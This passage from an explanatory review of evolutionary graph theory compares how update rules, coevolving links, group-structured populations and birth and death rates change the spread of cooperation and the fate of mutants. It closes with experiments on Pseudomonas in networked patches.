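This is a Stag Hunt, so in a large population cooperators win if they make up more than 62.5% of it at the start. The shape of the network doesn't affect the calculation, because links come and go before anyone changes strategy. When strategies change much faster than links, the network is effectively fixed and the results for fixed networks apply. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis similarly found in an experiment that cooperation lasted only if people could change their links often.

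The advantage in this example comes entirely from the shares of 90% and 50%, which the modeller has chosen. Perc and Szolnoki warn that it is unsurprising that cooperation evolves if cooperators aim to link only with cooperators. A player who drops defectors also has to recognise them, which network reciprocity does not require.

Takesue (2017), in *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma*, showed that an evolving network can make the update rule matter more. In the model, 1,000 players with an average of eight neighbours each play the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. At each step, either one strategy or one link may change. In a link step, if a randomly chosen link joins two defectors, one of them drops it and links to a random player instead. Cooperators never lose links this way and sometimes gain them, so they come to have more neighbours than defectors.

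In a strategy step, one player may copy another under the Fermi rule. Takesue compared three ways of deciding who copies whom.

| Who may copy whom | Links change and payoffs have no effect | Links change and T = 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random player copies a random neighbour | Full cooperation, even if links seldom change | Cooperation evolves easily, even if links seldom change |
| A random neighbour copies the random player | Cooperation declines | Changing links does not help |
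| The model picks a random link and decides the direction by chance | Neither strategy gains | In between, and very frequent link changes harm cooperation |

On a lattice where everyone has the same number of neighbours, these three procedures are identical, because every pair is equally likely to come up in either direction. They differ when some players have more neighbours than others. A random neighbour of a random player tends to have many links, so it is more likely to be a cooperator. In the first procedure, the neighbour is the one who may be copied, which helps cooperators even if payoffs play no part. In the second, the neighbour does the copying, so the player who changes strategy is more often a cooperator. Takesue points out that many earlier studies used the first procedure, so some of the cooperation they attributed to changing partners may have come from the direction of copying.

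A network can also grow during the game. In 2008 Julia Poncela and co-workers let new players link preferentially to existing players with high payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The growing population formed a scale-free network and sustained cooperation. But the cooperators sat mostly on nodes of intermediate degree, whereas on fixed scale-free networks they tend to occupy the largest hubs. The way a network forms can therefore matter as well as its final structure.

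These models still assume a rule for which links break and whom a player links to next. Szabó and colleagues mention work by Van Segbroeck and co-workers in which players copy this rule from their neighbours, along with strategies. The rule then evolves too, but the modeller still chooses how players copy it.

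## Can models be built whose results depend less on the update rule?

Letting the update rule evolve replaces one assumption with another. A different approach starts from why network models need an update rule. In most of them, each node always holds exactly one individual, so an offspring has nowhere to live unless a neighbour dies, and a neighbour's offspring must immediately replace any individual that dies. Birth, death and movement therefore happen in a single step, and the modeller has to choose their order and when fitness has an effect.

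This choice also determines how individuals move. On a star with 100 equally fit individuals, the hub reproduces as often as each leaf under birth-death updating. The hub's offspring are spread over 99 leaves, while a leaf's offspring all go to the hub, so each leaf sends the hub 99 times as many offspring as it receives. Under death-birth updating on the same star, the hub's offspring fill every vacant leaf, but a given leaf's offspring fill a vacant hub only one time in 99. The hub therefore sends each leaf 99 times as many offspring as it receives from that leaf.

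### Mutants with fixed fitness

The update rule also affects the fixation probability of mutants whose fitness does not depend on a game. A network is an amplifier of selection if it makes advantageous mutants more likely to fix, and harmful ones less likely, than in a well-mixed population. A suppressor of selection does the opposite. The star is an amplifier under birth-death updating but a suppressor under death-birth updating.

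Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics*, showed that this reversal also occurs on networks other than the star. They generated random networks of up to 14 nodes, including each possible link with a fixed probability, and calculated a mutant's exact chance of taking over each network at several levels of fitness. Under birth-death updating, almost all the networks were amplifiers, apart from those that behave exactly like a well-mixed population. Under death-birth updating, almost all were suppressors, and none was an amplifier. A ring under death-birth updating is neither an amplifier nor a suppressor, because it lowers the chances of both advantageous and harmful mutants.

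Most of these effects are weaker than the star's, since a mutant's chance of taking over on most random networks is close to that in a well-mixed population. The reversal also has exceptions. Allen, Sample and colleagues found networks that amplify selection under death-birth updating, but only for a limited range of advantages. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (2024) describes a class of networks that amplify selection under both rules for any advantage up to 20%. On these networks a modeller need not know which of the two rules applies, but a real population is unlikely to have such a structure by chance.

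### A group on every node

In *Toward a universal model for spatially structured populations*, Marrec, Lamberti and Bitbol (2020) put a well-mixed group on each node instead of an individual. Members divide more slowly as their group fills up, and death and migration each have their own rate. A birth doesn't have to cause a death, so the model needs no update rule. The modeller sets the migration rate along each link in each direction.

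Marrec and colleagues assumed that migration is so rare that each group consists entirely of mutants or entirely of residents by the time the next migrant arrives. A mutant must first take over its own group, and its descendants can then take over other groups one at a time. If every group sends out as many migrants as it receives, the mutant's chance of taking over every group is the same as when all groups are linked equally. On a star, this chance depends on the ratio between the migration rates from a leaf to the centre and from the centre to a leaf.

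The table applies their formula to 100 equal-sized groups, one of which, chosen at random, consists of mutants. A mutant migrant is 10% more likely to take over a resident group than a resident migrant is to take over a mutant group. Without this advantage, the chance would be 1% in every row.

| Leaf-to-centre rate divided by centre-to-leaf rate | Chance that mutants take over |
| --- | --- |
| 99 (as under birth-death updating) | 17.0% |
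| 10 | 15.8% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 1/10 | 2.2% |
| 1/99 (as under death-birth updating) | 1.1% |

The mutants probably start in a leaf. If migrants mostly move inwards, mutants often reach the centre and can spread from there. If migrants mostly move outwards, residents from the centre keep entering the leaves and usually wipe the mutants out. The two update rules thus correspond to opposite ends of one scale, the balance between inward and outward migration, which an experimenter can measure or set.

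Where mutants first appear also matters less in this model. With one individual per node, a star under birth-death updating is an amplifier if mutants are equally likely to appear at any node, but a suppressor if they appear among newborn offspring, most of which land on the hub. In the group model, individuals divide equally often everywhere, so the two assumptions are equivalent.

These results hold only when migration is rare. Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023) report in *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs* that the star suppresses selection when migration is frequent, whatever the direction of movement.

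### Cooperation between members of a group

Moawad and colleagues also added the donation game to the model, with individuals playing everyone in their own group and nobody else. They calculated a cooperator's chance of taking over when groups form a ring, a star, a square lattice or a fully connected network, and found that cooperation was not favoured on any of them.

In a group of N members, a cooperator always earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector, as in any well-mixed population. In a group of 18 with c = 1, the gap is 1.1 if b = 2 and 2.2 if b = 20, so a larger benefit puts cooperators at a greater disadvantage. Cooperators therefore behave like mutants with a fixed disadvantage. A star with mostly outward migration improves their chances slightly because it weakens selection of every kind, but they still do worse than a neutral mutant.

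The model avoids the update rule partly by leaving out a feature that network reciprocity requires. Individuals help and compete within the same group, and the network only links groups through migration. Moawad and colleagues argue that cooperation fails because the model separates the scale of the group from the scale of the network, not because the groups are large. The result applies better to bacteria that share an enzyme within a patch than to households that each help a different set of neighbours.

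It also depends on the assumption that a group of cooperators sends out no more migrants than a group of defectors. If more productive groups send out more migrants, the share of cooperators can rise in the whole population while falling in every group. Suppose one group has 80 cooperators and 20 defectors, and another has 20 cooperators and 80 defectors. The first grows to 400 members, of whom 77.5% cooperate, and the second to 200, of whom 17.5% cooperate. The share of cooperators has fallen in both groups but risen from 50% to 57.5% in the whole population.

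When groups compete directly, the results again depend on the update rule, this time on whether selection among groups is local or global. In Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, groups of about 100 individuals sit on a ring. Individuals play a Prisoner's Dilemma within their own group and against neighbouring groups. When a group splits, one half replaces a neighbouring group. Cooperation can survive, but it reaches higher levels when neighbouring groups compete to split or survive than when the model compares all groups on the ring.

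### Deriving the rule from birth and death rates

*Evolutionary graph theory derived from eco-evolutionary dynamics* (Pattni, Overton and Sharkey, 2020) still models individuals, but sites can be empty or crowded. Individuals give birth and die at their own rates, offspring land on neighbouring sites, and individuals that share a site may kill each other through competition. When deaths on crowded sites and births into empty ones are sped up without limit, every site holds one individual, as in the usual models, but the update rule follows from the rates.

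If competitors are evenly matched, an individual's offspring replace a given neighbour at the rate

sβw/2 + d × (βw divided by the sum of βw over everyone who could fill the site).

Here β is an individual's birth rate, w is the weight of its link to the site, s is the chance that an offspring survives landing on an occupied site, and d is the natural death rate. The first term covers offspring that land on an occupied site and fight for it with even odds. The second covers sites freed by the occupant's death. If nobody dies naturally (d = 0), only the first term remains, and on a suitably weighted network this is birth-death updating. If offspring cannot survive on occupied sites (s = 0), only the second remains, which is death-birth updating.

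The update rule then depends on the organism's biology. For a disease, a site is a host, a birth is an infection and a death is a recovery. If an infected host cannot catch a second strain, competition between strains resembles death-birth updating. Not every rule has such an interpretation. Pattni and colleagues could not obtain bD, in which fitness affects which neighbour an offspring displaces, from a model where offspring move at birth.

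Dew and Overton (2025) used this model in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* to find the value of d at which the star changes from amplifier to suppressor. They let all offspring survive on landing (s = 1), set the residents' birth rate to 1 and raised d from zero. In a large star of N sites, the change happens before d reaches about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 sites and 0.01 for 10,000.

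Natural deaths weaken selection on a star because only the hub can fill an empty leaf, regardless of the fitness of the individual at the hub. An individual that holds the hub briefly can also fill several leaves in a row, which increases the role of chance. Dew and Overton's result implies that in a very large star, a mutant with birth rate r takes over with probability (r − 1)/(r + 4d), compared with (r − 1)/r in a well-mixed population. For r = 1.1, the probability on the star is 6.7% at d = 0.1 and 2.0% at d = 1, compared with 9.1% in a well-mixed population.

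The derivation assumes that d is well above 1/√N, so this value is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than an exact limit. In simulations of up to 50 sites, with a mutant that reproduced three times as fast as residents, the change occurred below it. Since some individuals in nearly all species die of causes other than crowding, a large star of this kind should almost always suppress selection. This conclusion does not require choosing between the two rules, but it assumes that each site holds one individual and that offspring move only at birth.

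Both studies calculated results only for fixed fitness. For the donation game on a regular network, Zukewich and colleagues' threshold of k/δ, where δ is the share of death-birth steps, suggests that cooperation would need a very large benefit-to-cost ratio to spread among organisms that rarely die naturally. Whether cooperation spreads would then depend on the death rate, so the derivation makes the dependence on the update rule measurable but does not remove it.

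### The mixture as a parameter

Brewster and colleagues studied the same mixture on networks of any shape without deriving it from ecology. They first considered neutral mutants, whose chances depend only on where they start. Their formulas give the following chances on a star of ten.

| Share of death-birth steps (δ) | Mutant starts at the hub | Mutant starts at a leaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2% | 11.0% |
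| 1/2 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.6% |

Averaged over all starting nodes, the chance is 1/N for every δ. Brewster and colleagues proved that when δ is 1/2, it is 1/N from each node separately on every network with equal link weights. To see why, suppose a link joins an individual with 2 neighbours to one with 50. Under birth-death updating, the first replaces the second with probability 1/2 whenever it reproduces, and the second replaces the first with probability 1/50. Under death-birth updating, these two probabilities swap. With equal shares of the two rules, each is equally likely to replace the other. This holds for every link, so the expected number of mutants never changes, and a single mutant must have a 1/N chance.

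At other values of δ, the result of a mixture need not lie between those of the two pure rules, as is also true when players mix imitation with random copying. On one network of seven nodes, a mutant starting at a particular node had less than a 1/7 chance of taking over under either pure rule, but exactly a 1/7 chance under the equal mixture.

The equal mixture removes the effect of position only for neutral mutants. For mutants with a fixed advantage, the outcome still depends on δ. Brewster and colleagues derived exact formulas for these mutants on rings and stars, and bounds on how long a takeover lasts. They also cite a proof that including any death-birth steps limits amplification to a certain range of advantages, while pure birth-death updating has no such limit. They did not study games, and they regard estimating δ for a real population as speculative, partly because several values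 of δ might fit the same data.

### Tests with bacteria

The group model is the easiest of the three to test because experimenters can control migration between groups of microbes. Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023), in *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in sets of four patches, connected either as a star or all to all. They added a strain whose antibiotic resistance gave it an advantage of about 20%, and moved bacteria between patches every day.

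| Migration per day | Where the resistant strain spread faster |
| --- | --- |
| 20% or 30% | All patches connected |
| 1% or 10% | No clear difference |
| 0.01% or less | Star, but only for a few days |

In a second experiment, they changed the direction of migration. When migration was low, the star had an advantage only if more bacteria moved towards the hub than away from it, as Marrec and colleagues had predicted. This advantage was modest (p = 0.02) and was based on six replicates of each arrangement.

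The experiments measured how fast the resistant strain spread, whereas the models predict whether a single mutant takes over. The strain started at one cell in a thousand, in populations of about ten million. Thousands of cells with a 20% advantage are very unlikely to die out in any arrangement. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* (2024) also notes that models and experiments consider different conditions, and proposes experiments to close the gap.

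In *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Chakraborty and Kassen (2026) let mutations arise on their own for about 100 generations. Bacteria in patches connected as a star adapted up to 1.5 times as fast as those in fully connected patches when populations were small, but no faster when populations were large. In a large population, many beneficial mutations compete at once, and the models of a single mutant leave out this competition.

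Neither experiment involved cooperation, but a similar set of patches could hold a strain that grows more slowly because it makes an enzyme its neighbours can use. Moawad and colleagues' model predicts that this strain would lose to one that makes no enzyme, however the patches were connected, unless the more productive patches also sent out more migrants.
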